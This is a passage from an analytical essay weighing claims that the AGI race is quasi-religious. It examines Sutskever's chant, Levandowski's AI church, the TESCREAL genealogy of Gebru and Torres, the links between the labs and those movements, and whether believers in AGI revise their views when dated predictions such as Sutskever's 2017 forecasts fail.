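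None of the four definitions treats religion as belief without evidence. Tylor thought that people arrived at religious ideas by reasoning about real questions, such as what explains life. Many poorly supported convictions, like an investor's faith in a failing company, are not religious. Hao's premise is also weaker now than when she recorded the interview in 2025, because believers can cite the success of AI agents at long programming jobs as at least some evidence.

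### The chant, the blog post, the church and the shaking voices

Four stories often come up as evidence that people in the industry hold AGI as a faith. The best-documented ones have the least to do with building AGI.

The most famous story concerns Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. In November 2023 Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that Sutskever had led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI" at the company's 2022 holiday party. Their article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees. Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, asked Hao about the chant and Sutskever's role. She replied that nobody knew if he had "led this thing", which could mean either the chant or the attempt to remove Sam Altman that month. MIT Technology Review later placed the chants at team meetings. In the passage that Machine Learning Times quotes, Sutskever "is said to have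 led" them. People at OpenAI probably did chant the phrase, but the accounts don't establish how often they did it or whether they were joking.

Hao's explanation of what Sutskever meant by the chant is more telling than the chant. She told Hendrix that Sutskever used to remind colleagues they were building a superintelligence that would love humans and be loved in return, and that this would bring humanity to "nirvana". That is a promise of salvation in religious language. But Hao also attributes his fervour to temperament. As a doctoral student, long before OpenAI existed, he would do one-handed handstand push-ups when a research idea excited him.

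Sutskever also talked with colleagues about building a bunker and told them that going inside would be optional, according to Hao's reporting, which Al-Sibai relays in *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"*. Fortune (2025) reported that he expected governments to want the technology, which is a more worldly reason than the plan's resemblance to a sect's preparations for the end of the world might suggest.

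Altman's post *Successful people*, which is still on his blog, repeats a saying he heard from the technology executive Qi Lu that ends "The most successful people create religions." Altman comments that the best founders "are on a mission to create something closer to a religion", and that forming a company turns out to be the easiest way to do it. Hao dates the post to 2013, two years before OpenAI began. She opens her book with the saying, and in interviews she has paraphrased Altman's comment as advice that the best way to build a religion is to build a company.

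The original post is milder. It doesn't mention AI, and Altman concludes that big companies rarely come from pivots, meaning sudden changes of business plan. The post shows that he had noticed how useful conviction is to a founder, but either a sincere believer or a manager who saw belief as a way to recruit and keep staff could have written it. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao says it is really hard to tell whether Altman is a believer or has just found it politically useful to draw on these beliefs.

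The best-documented case is Way of the Future, the church Anthony Levandowski set up in 2015. Levandowski, an engineer who made a fortune from self-driving cars, told the American tax authorities that it would promote "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence", Epstein reports. In 2017 he told *Wired* that the coming AI would effectively be a god, though "not a god in the sense that it makes lightning or causes hurricanes". According to Wendland (2022), in *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?*, the founders also meant to remind the deity that they had created it, and they expected favours in return.

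The church dissolved at the end of 2020, according to Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). A TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot says that it gave its whole fund of $175,172 to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, and that its tax filings show the same balance as far back as 2017. The unchanged balance suggests that the church was never very active, since donations or spending on services would have changed it. Levandowski announced a revival in November 2023 and said that a "couple thousand people" had joined, though this is his own figure.

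Levandowski's church, Way of the Future, would count as a religion under nearly any functional definition if its members really worshipped together, and it came closer than any lab to meeting Tylor's definition. But it is weak evidence about the AGI race, because Levandowski didn't run a frontier lab and no lab has adopted his church.

Karen Hao told TechCrunch that she had interviewed people "whose voices were shaking from the fervor of their beliefs in AGI" (Bellan, 2025, *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI, AGI evangelists*). This remark is the hardest evidence to assess, partly because it includes no names or numbers. Hao has an unusually broad basis for such a judgement, since her 2025 article in *The Atlantic* drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* But her remark would be much stronger evidence if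 fifty of them had shaking voices than if five did, and a doomer's voice might also shake from ordinary fear.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that the religious language is a metaphor or a joke. Engineers who call AGI a god may mean it no more literally than a football commentator who calls a save miraculous. Epstein recalls a favourite teacher, the atheist rabbi Sherwin Wine, saying that there was no God but that there might be one in the future. At the time, Epstein took this as sarcasm. He answers the objection by citing Lincoln Cannon, a leading theologian of Mormon Transhumanism, who said of the resurrection of the dead and the singularity, "In my mind they're the same thing."

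Cannon clearly isn't joking, but he was religious by any definition before AI was a factor, so we can't tell from his case what secular engineers mean. His case shows that a person can combine the two beliefs, while an engineer who is joking may have neither. The religious language may also be salesmanship. In The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*, the religion scholars J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen take the comparison with religion seriously but still describe the industry's talk of inevitability and magic as a marketing tool.

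Critics of the comparison also point out that any large prediction resembles prophecy. Climate scientists, for example, predict disaster and urge people to change their ways before it is too late. Geraci partly concedes this point in *Engineering Prophecies*, noting that Kurzweil and Moravec argue from actual technical achievements and the trend in them, which on the face of it is more promising than reporting a nighttime vision.

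The best answer is that Geraci's parallel involves more than prediction. A climate forecast contains a catastrophe but no release from the body and no perfect world afterwards, so it matches at most part of the pattern. This answer upholds the claim about Moravec and Kurzweil but narrows it. Someone who forecasts only that AI will do most office work by 2030 is making a large prediction, but it has none of Geraci's three elements. How that person reacts if the forecast fails would be better evidence of whether the belief is religious than how the forecast sounds.

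A deeper problem is that a similar structure doesn't show a shared cause. Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' "The Religion of Technology"* suggests that people wanted better technology anyway and justified it afterwards in whatever terms their culture offered. In a Christian culture those terms were Christian, partly because inventors who didn't show that true religion supported them risked being suspected of worldliness or even magic. If so, religion was how people publicly justified technology and had little to do with why they developed it.

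Noble can answer that his subjects often wrote about immortality when nobody required them to. By Turing's day an engineer could propose a computer without mentioning the soul. Still, if Epstein is right that such stories grow out of the fear of death, Christians and AI researchers could have come up with similar ones independently. Gebru and Torres's claim that the race inherited its aims from the TESCREAL movements likewise needs evidence of actual contact between people, not just resemblance.

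Companies from countries without a Christian majority offer a rough test of Noble's version. If Christian hopes were necessary for the pursuit of AGI, these companies should show little interest in it, but the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have both made AGI their aim. They may have copied the goal from American labs, in which case a Christian inheritance could still explain where it came from, but not why they pursue it now.

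The Frailest Thing gives a different reason to suspect a religious cause. It argues that projects as vast as spaceflight and AI need equally large motives, perhaps something akin to religious devotion. But its own example, whether the United States would have gone to the Moon without the Cold War, undermines this argument by suggesting that rivalry between states can motivate enormous projects too.

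The last objection is that all the vivid stories come from a few people. Sutskever appears in two of the best-known ones, and another is entirely about Levandowski. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has had long off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs, described a mixture of motives to Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026. Some researchers were optimistic about what AI would do for humanity. Others thought the technology was coming whatever they did, or wanted to secure their own place before AI left most people in a "permanent underclass". A few prominent people didn't care whether humans stayed in charge, or even preferred that AIs take over, but Sun didn't think this view was common in the labs.

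Sun also replies that very few people can build frontier AI, so their personal beliefs can shape decisions that affect everyone. One chief scientist with a vision of nirvana may influence a lab more than several hundred colleagues with ordinary ambitions. How much more depends on how hard that person is to replace. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence, and OpenAI went on building larger models without him. This suggests that by then the company could do without its most fervent known believer, though it doesn't show that the company could have started without him.

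### What "quasi-religious" can accurately mean

Some scholars of religion define it by counting several features rather than requiring a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with five: belief in superempirical beings or powers, ethical norms, worship rituals, benefits that participants expect from taking part, and a sense of being a distinct community. A way of life with three of the five is a borderline religion, while one with two is not a religion, though scholars might call it a "quasi-religion" and find it worth comparing with religions.

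Committed believers in AGI score two or three. They have ethical norms about how to build AI and who should build it, and many see themselves as a community apart. Some also expect to escape death, a benefit like those that religions promise. Believers in AGI have no superempirical beings, and they have no worship outside Levandowski's church. "Quasi-religious" is a fair description but a weak one, because devoted football supporters, with their songs and loyalties, would score about the same.

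The term "religious" is more useful if it depends on both the content of a belief and its function in people's lives. It could refer to people who believe in an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of history, and whose belief is also their ultimate concern or the bond of a community. Football fans would not qualify, because fandom has no such doctrine. Nor would an investor who enjoys Kurzweil's books but doesn't build a life or community around them. Marxists who expect history to end in a classless society and live for the revolution would qualify, as would people who expect AGI to save or destroy humanity and have arranged their lives accordingly.

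"Quasi-religious" in this sense differs from the theological charge of idolatry, which assumes that there is a true God and that the machine has taken his place. The word describes particular people or groups, so a critic has to name them to use it accurately. If Hao's sources are right, it fits Sutskever. Hao could not tell whether it fits Altman, even after years of reporting on his company. Nothing suggests that it fits most of the people who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026.

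## Whether AI companies inherited their goals from transhumanism and related movements

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that AI companies took their goal from a quasi-religious movement. This could be true even if few of the companies' staff are believers today. To prove it, Gebru and Torres need to show that the goal passed from the movement to the companies through people, writings or money, and such links usually leave a record.

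### The argument in *First Monday*

Gebru and Torres made their case in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary with the same title, says they drew on writings by leading figures in AGI, investigative reporting about who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements. Most of the dates below come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper.

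| Movement | Starting point | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | 1957 (the word), late 1980s (the movement) | People should use technology to surpass the limits of the human body and mind |
| Extropianism | 1988 | Intelligence, order and lifespans can grow without limit, helped by free markets |
| Singularitarianism | 1991 | Self-improving AI will cause a singularity, and people should help bring it about |
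| Cosmism (modern) | 2010 | Humans will merge with machines, spread through the universe and re-engineer it |
| Rationalism | 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better, above all about AI |
| Effective altruism | 2011 | People should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Late 2010s | Improving the far future is a key moral priority |

Gebru and Torres reason roughly as follows:

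1. The seven movements share so many founders, members and funders that they form a single bundle.
2. The bundle descends from eugenics, by way of transhumanism.
3. Its followers think that AGI could bring utopia, and that AGI built badly could bring extinction.
4. Followers of the bundle founded, funded or inspired the leading labs.
5. The bundle therefore drives the race, even though many people who work on AGI don't share its beliefs.

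Torres writes in *TESCREAL*, an entry for an Oxford encyclopedia, that techno-utopian ideologies have "inspired, launched, sustained, and accelerated" the race. These are separate claims. Evidence about who founded DeepMind in 2010 can help show what launched the race, but it is weak evidence of what sustains it in 2026.

The movements had overlapping leaders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom posted to the Extropians' mailing list, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and wrote a 2003 paper from which longtermism grew. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early Extropian, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and the rationalist forum LessWrong in 2009.

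It is harder to say who else belongs. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". Under the second, looser definition, an engineer who reads LessWrong and gives to a malaria charity that effective altruists recommend could qualify without having any view about posthumans.

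The link to eugenics starts with the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Early eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres see a second wave in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer the same improvement within one generation, and they consider the TESCREAL movements an example of it. They also point to the movements' preoccupation with IQ and to racist statements by leading members. Bostrom, for instance, once wrote to the Extropian mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He later apologised for a slur in the email, but Torres says he did not withdraw the claim.

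This history matters for judging the movements, but it does little to explain why companies are racing to build AGI. It is hard to name a decision at DeepMind or OpenAI that depended on Huxley being a eugenicist. Some early AGI researchers even found the association a handicap. According to Globaia, contributors to the first book on AGI noted that "general intelligence" was an unpopular subject, partly because of the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book about IQ, class and race.

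It is also easy to construct a genealogy like this one for the critics' own ideas. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's language about millenarianism to twentieth-century Christian debates about the end times. Even if that is correct, it doesn't show that they are wrong about AI companies.

### What the links to each lab show

DeepMind has the oldest links to these movements. Shane Legg, one of its founders, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for the 2007 book, which Ben Goertzel co-edited. Goertzel wanted a "transhuman AGI" and later wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. So Legg was in contact with the movements before DeepMind existed, and he shared at least one of their goals. But in the case of the name, it was Legg who influenced Goertzel.

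In August 2010 Demis Hassabis gave a talk on ways to build AGI at the Singularity Summit (described in JPT's *DeepMind and Google*). Afterwards he approached the investor Peter Thiel and secured funding for DeepMind. Thiel had also given more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a rationalist and major donor to work on existential risk, invested in DeepMind too, though Tallinn's fund invested after the first round and got only about 1% of the company.

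The movements' network thus helped DeepMind raise money when few investors would have taken AGI seriously. That probably affected when the company could start, but it doesn't show where Hassabis got the idea, since he was already looking for money to build AGI when he went to Thiel. His background was in other fields. Edge's *Demis Hassabis* lists childhood chess, a best-selling computer game at 17, a computer science degree and a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience.

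OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky interested him and many others in AGI and played a "critical" part in the decision to found the company, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* This is evidence of influence rather than just acquaintance, because Altman names both the person and the decision. But he was looking back on a decision made years earlier, and he may have enjoyed crediting a critic who wants companies like his to stop. The founders' emails from the time are a better guide to their reasons.

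Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) may also have played a part. Bostrom argued that doom was the default outcome of a misaligned AGI, meaning one whose goals conflict with human interests, but still thought people should build an aligned one. Globaia reports that the book influenced both Musk and Thiel. In 2015, they joined Altman and others in pledging $1 billion to OpenAI. The timing and subject of the book are consistent with it having influenced them, though people already worried about AI are also more likely to read such a book.

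Other links to OpenAI are weaker. Open Philanthropy, the largest effective-altruist funder, gave it $30 million in 2017, two years after OpenAI had set its goal. Altman put $180 million into a company that tries to extend human life and signed up with another that preserves brains in the hope of uploading them to computers. These choices show that he shares some transhumanist hopes, but not that those hopes led him to start OpenAI.

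Some AI company leaders still use the movements' vocabulary. In July 2026 Altman said that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that he had been waiting for this all his life. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Musk agrees and that Hassabis has placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers "the AI exponential". By 2026 the word "singularity" was so common that using it is weak evidence of where anyone's goals came from. Altman's remark about waiting all his life is stronger evidence, if his memory is accurate.

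Anthropic has the most ties to these movements. Many of its founders had connections to effective altruism (EA) when they left OpenAI over safety, and Torres calls the company "essentially an EA company". Its president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. Carlsmith, a philosopher, left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

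Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, most of it from people Gebru and Torres associate with transhumanism and related movements. Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz were early investors. The largest sum, $500 million, came from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency companies, but they invested after the initial round and bought non-voting shares.

This evidence shows that effective altruism influenced who works at Anthropic and how much they worry about safety. It explains less about why they build AGI, because the founders were already doing that at OpenAI. The early investments are also small compared with what Anthropic has raised since. Without effective altruism, the founders might have stayed at OpenAI, and the race would have had one fewer leading competitor, which may have slowed it.

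Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises the company. That link shows only that the people involved know each other. Musk's own words are better evidence. In 2022 he called a book on longtermism by the philosopher William MacAskill "a close match for my philosophy". But he had helped found OpenAI seven years earlier, so the remark can't show that longtermism gave him the goal of building artificial general intelligence.

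### Older sources of the goal

Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account "is highly polemical" and ignores many strands of AI's history that don't fit it. He added that if few scholars have engaged with it seriously, it is because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres replied that the framework is new and that scholars increasingly use it. Torres also said that whether something is polemical depends on who is judging it, and that people have good reason to be upset by a movement so powerful, dangerous and often racist.

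That reply addresses Lazar's complaint about tone but not the one about history. Alan Turing asked in 1950 whether machines could think and proposed testing them by conversation. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the Dartmouth proposal of 1955 to John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. The proposal came two years before Huxley popularised "transhumanism" and 33 years before the Extropians organised. The Algorithmic Bridge points out that the field's founders felt no need to add the word "general", since they were all aiming at machines that could do what humans do.

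These movements also took one of their central beliefs from people who were already thinking about AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Singularitarians later built their movement around this idea.

The labs' methods have another source, connectionism, which tries to produce intelligence with networks of simple units loosely modelled on neurons. Researchers began building such networks in the 1950s, lost interest, and returned to them in the 1980s. Their work led to deep learning, the basis of today's frontier models. Before joining OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever studied under Geoffrey Hinton, a leading connectionist. A researcher could adopt AGI as a goal without reading any transhumanist literature, by noticing that larger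 networks kept learning to do more.

Gebru and Torres could reasonably answer that the movements kept an old goal alive while most of the field neglected it. The founders of AI wanted general intelligence, but after decades of failed promises their successors mostly gave up on it and worked on narrow tasks. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that interest in AGI revived in the 2010s, when companies like OpenAI seized on the term. In between, Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the novelist Vernor Vinge had built up a loosely shared vision of what AI might do, according to a Lawfare review of a book by Adam Becker. The evidence about DeepMind and OpenAI supports this account better than it supports the claim that the goal began with the movements.

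### The quarrel between doomers and accelerationists

Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects that the label groups together people who disagree about whether AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that wouldn't wipe out humanity, and he wants research to stop indefinitely. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen thinks AI will transform the world much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it to bring either extinction or immortality.

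Brennan somewhat understates what Andreessen expects of AI. Truthdig quotes him predicting that it will help with everything "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel", a larger effect than the internet has had. The two men still want opposite things from AI companies.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, also criticizes Torres for treating anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as accepting them all. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI and have no interest in transhumanism or settling space, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these movements. Brennan concedes that the concept helps outsiders see what the two camps both take for granted. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars.

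Torres accepts that the camps are hostile but calls their conflict a family dispute. Such disputes "can be vicious", Torres told Religion News Service, but the people in them share almost everything else. Brennan partly agrees, remarking that Lutherans most hate a different kind of Lutheran.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, best supports Torres's comparison. It gained a following in 2023, partly as a parody of effective altruism. Its supporters want rapid AI development without regulation. An early website said they had "no affinity for biological humans" and promised to preserve "the light of technocapital". Guillaume Verdon, a leading proponent, argues that failing to accelerate is the real existential risk. Andreessen made a related moral argument in 2023, writing that slowing AI would lead to deaths and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder", as *Deep Hype in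 Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes him.

E/acc is not in the acronym, but Torres counts it as part of the bundle because e/accs and effective altruists both ultimately want a civilisation that spans many galaxies. According to Torres, they disagree only about timing, since many effective altruists think society isn't ready for superintelligence yet and e/accs think it is. E/acc arrived too late to have given DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic their goals. It could at most have helped them resist regulation or made speed more respectable.

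The family comparison is a good answer to the charge that the bundle has nothing in common, but it doesn't explain well what drives the race. Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, but that belief doesn't explain why Congress passed a tax cut that one party supported and the other opposed. In the same way, hopes for a galactic civilisation can't explain why someone builds AGI now if people with the same hopes are trying to prevent it. Their disagreement about timing matters most in an argument about the pace of AI development.

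### Competitors from outside the movements

Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek have much weaker ties to the seven movements. *‘It’s missing something’* (2025) reports Mark Zuckerberg's announcement in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight". By then, Meta had been selling advertising for two decades. DeepSeek came out of a Chinese hedge fund, far from the Bay Area circles where rationalists and effective altruists meet.

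In the Truthdig article, Torres says that Microsoft and Google "are of course driven by the profit motive" but that the bundle is an equally integral part of the explanation. If every transhumanist, rationalist and effective altruist left the industry tomorrow, Anthropic would lose many of its senior people. Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek would lose far fewer and would still have their customers, data centres and rivals. The race would probably go on, perhaps with less safety research, so the movements don't seem necessary to sustain it.

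Transhumanist and related beliefs may have been necessary for the race to start when it did. Google acquired its AGI lab by buying DeepMind, Microsoft gained access to one through OpenAI, and Meta and DeepSeek took up AGI after both labs were well known. A company can copy a competitor's goal without sharing the beliefs that first made it attractive. If DeepMind had failed to find investors in 2010 and nobody had founded OpenAI in 2015, the larger companies might have kept to narrower products for longer. They would probably have pursued AGI eventually, since deep learning was improving quickly and Google had plenty of money and data.

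### People who want AGI stopped

In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that the singularity was a good thing and that people should help make it happen, but he later changed his mind. His Singularity Institute is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Clark reports in *Import AI 421* that the institute's researchers have set out the technical tools needed to slow or halt AI progress. Its leaders wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky has endorsed military strikes on data centres if nothing else will stop AGI.

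Yudkowsky is not taking part in the race, since he would go to war to stop anyone from building AGI now. Torres can fairly say that he still hopes humanity will eventually have posthuman descendants. When someone asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky answered that enough must survive to repopulate the Earth, because there would then still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday".

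If Altman's account is right, Yudkowsky helped start the race even though he warned about superintelligence. He spent years telling clever and wealthy people that it was possible and would decide the future, and some of them decided to build it. On that account, Gebru and Torres can include him in the history of the race, but not among the people whose aims it serves.

The movements have a clearer claim to have created the study of AI safety. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes them as overlapping communities whose ideas led to research on alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people want. Some of this research also helps companies sell AI, and concern about safety led Anthropic's founders to start another competitor. *Whose Safety?* (2026) generalises from cases like this, saying that the threat of apocalypse "animates their quest to develop it first".

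That describes some people who fear AGI, but others do the reverse. Brennan has friends at Anthropic and knows people who think the company is part of the problem. At some parties in the Bay Area, Brennan says, half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. The two halves largely agree about how powerful and dangerous AGI would be. Those who build it tend to think that if they don't, someone less careful will. Someone could believe that without any interest in transhumanism.

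## Whether belief in AGI responds to evidence

Karen Hao told Scientific American that AGI is "a faith-based idea" and "not a scientific idea". Faith here means a conviction that does not change with evidence. Many religious people would reject this definition, because they have doubts and revise their views, but it is what critics of AGI usually mean by the word. A bold forecast can be just as confident and unpopular, but the forecaster can name evidence that would make them less confident, and becomes less confident when it appears.

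A changed prediction date is not enough to show whether someone's belief in AGI responds to evidence or rests on faith. Suppose that in 2020 someone gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2025, a 40% chance of arriving later and a 10% chance of never arriving. By January 2026 it has not arrived. They thought a late arrival four times as likely as none, and nothing has changed that ratio, so the chance of a late arrival is now 80% and the chance of none is 20%. They should expect AGI later than before and think it twice as likely never to arrive. Someone who moves the date but keeps the chance of no arrival at 10% has not counted the missed date as evidence against AGI ever arriving, and someone who does this repeatedly is relying on faith.

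### AGI as a conspiracy theory

The journalist Will Douglas Heaven thinks that believers in AGI fail this kind of test. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025), he argues roughly as follows:

1. A conspiracy theory has a scheme flexible enough to keep people believing when things go wrong, a better future that depends on uncovering hidden truths, and a hope of salvation from the horrors of this world.
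2. Belief in AGI has all of these features.
3. It is especially flexible, because nobody agrees on what AGI is or knows how to build it. When a predicted date passes, believers set another.
4. Belief in AGI therefore works much like belief in a conspiracy theory.

Heaven admits that the analogy is imperfect. In the essay, which also circulates as MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?*, he says he doesn't mean to dismiss the field's "often jaw-dropping results".

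Heaven's main example of a failed expectation is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in summer 2025. Enthusiasts had hoped for a much larger improvement, but they moved back their predicted dates for AGI rather than conclude that it was unattainable, or at least that language models would not lead to it. Heaven compares this with People Unlimited, a community in Arizona that Jeremy Cohen studied before turning to AGI. Its members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, including two founders, the others decided that the dead must have done something wrong. Cohen told Heaven that "the general consensus was that every death was a suicide."

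People Unlimited had faith in the sense used here, because no death could count as evidence against its doctrine. The reaction to GPT-5 is a much weaker example of faith. A disappointing model is some evidence that AGI is further away, and the enthusiasts responded by expecting it later. Giving up on AGI because of one model would have been an overreaction, and within about a year AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Heaven gives no evidence that the enthusiasts stayed just as sure as before that AGI would come, which he would need to show that they had faith.

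His point about definitions is better. Fortune (2025) quoted Dario Amodei as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". That year is almost over, and nobody can say whether Amodei was right, because "could" allows for any outcome and AGI is already here by some definitions, including one that his sister Daniela has suggested.

Executives can also use predicted dates for AGI to attract recruits, and may not believe the dates themselves. A senior executive at an AI company told MIT Technology Review that AGI always needs to be six months to a year away. The executive said that if it were any further off, the company couldn't recruit people from the trading firm Jane Street, and if it were almost here, there would be no point in joining.

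David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, expects AGI in perhaps five years. He told Heaven that the article of faith is the idea that AGI won't happen, though he added that no one knows for sure. Krueger also thinks that superhuman AI will kill everybody and wants development to stop immediately, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain his forecast.

The arrival of AGI would settle the disagreement between believers, who say it will come eventually, and sceptics, who say it never will. No amount of waiting can settle it in the sceptics' favour, because AGI could still arrive later. Evidence can count against either side sooner only if that side commits to dates or intermediate results.

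Writers on failed predictions usually cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had infiltrated a small group near Chicago that expected a catastrophic flood in December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, members responded to the failure by trying harder to win converts, because new believers eased the discomfort of having been wrong. In 2025 Thomas Kelly used newly unsealed archives to argue that this account is false. He found that the group had sought converts before the date and broke up soon after it, and that its leader recanted. The researchers had also interfered, for example by inventing psychic messages. If Kelly is right, the group's belief did not survive the failed prediction, and the case gives no reason to expect believers in AGI to become more fervent after a missed date.

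### What OpenAI predicted in 2017

Dated predictions by a committed believer are a fairer test. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes progress reports that Ilya Sutskever sent in June and July 2017 to Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, two of his OpenAI co-founders. Sutskever was writing privately to people who knew the work, so he had less room for showmanship than in a public speech, but he did want money. In his 12 July report he asked to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible.

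That report contains most of these predictions:

| Prediction | Due | Result by then | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bot beats all humans at the one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2 | August 2017 | Mostly right | Mostly right |
| OpenAI completely solves adversarial examples | End of August 2017 | Wrong | Still wrong |
| A physical robot hand solves a Rubik's cube | September 2017 | Wrong | Right, two years late |
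| Robotics is "completely solved" | July 2020 | Wrong | Still wrong |
| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Wrong for neural networks | Right |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | Wrong | Right or nearly so |
| Chatbots are convincing, but none passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Partly right | Chatbots are convincing |

The Dota bot beat leading professionals at a tournament in August 2017. Sutskever had reported in July that unconventional strategies no longer worked against it, but other players soon found some that did.

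An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an AI system misreads it. Sutskever gave OpenAI seven weeks to solve this problem completely. Eight days later he reported that the team had released an adversarial example that could fool a camera from all angles at once, so the attacks were still improving. Robustness to such attacks was still an active research area in 2025, according to a report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025).

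The robotics prediction did worst. OpenAI's robot hand solved a real Rubik's cube in October 2019, but it failed on most of the hardest scrambles, and the company closed its robotics team in 2021. AAAI said in 2025 that nobody could yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. Robotics was still not completely solved in November 2026, when Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that AI would be able to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed the following year. He made the prediction in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast.

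AI took longer than Sutskever expected to master mathematics and programming. By 2020, an older kind of automated reasoning software had settled a few open problems, but neural networks, which Sutskever was betting on, had not proved a famous theorem. Six years later, an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a foundation had offered $1 million each. In early 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the median contestant in programming contests. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, which no human team managed.

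Whether the prediction about chatbots came true depends on what "convincing" means. In mid-2020, the best chatbots could hold short conversations that often read as if a person had written them, but they soon lost track of the conversation. Few people would have disputed the prediction after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Sutskever was also right that no chatbot would pass the Turing test within the three years.

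At most one of the four predictions for 2020 came true on time, but three had come true, or nearly so, by the end of 2026. Sutskever was much better at predicting what AI would do than when it would do it, and he did worst with machines that have to act in the physical world.

His forecast for AGI was harder to score. He thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment could use enough computing power for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He thought finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. This implied some chance of AGI between 2023 and 2025, but no outcome could refute the forecast because he didn't say how large the chance was.

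He was more specific about the cost, writing that people could build AGI with less than $10 billion in hardware. Microsoft alone has since put $13.8 billion into OpenAI, so the estimate looks too low, unless a model from before spending rose sharply counts as AGI. He also expected the decisive experiments to take place in simulations where agents compete, but the models that came closest to AGI learned mainly from text.

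Being wrong this often shows overconfidence, which is different from faith. Sutskever's emails also show him changing his mind. In February 2016 he told Musk that "we lack key ideas" and that massive clusters of computers "play a less important role". By July 2017 he thought that hardware determined which breakthroughs were possible, and that with enough of it researchers would find the right algorithms. He cited recent results from Google and Facebook showing that hundreds of processors could work together on one large experiment, which had been impractical until then. OpenAI later also shifted its focus from robots and games to language.

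Neither Sutskever nor the company stopped expecting AGI, possibly because nothing would have persuaded them to. But unlike People Unlimited, they also had a reason to keep expecting it, because they kept seeing predictions come true, even if late.

### What sceptics predicted

Critics often cite a survey that AAAI carried out for its 2025 report, in which 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students. Most (67%) were mainly affiliated with academia, and 19% with corporate research. Just over half were in North America.

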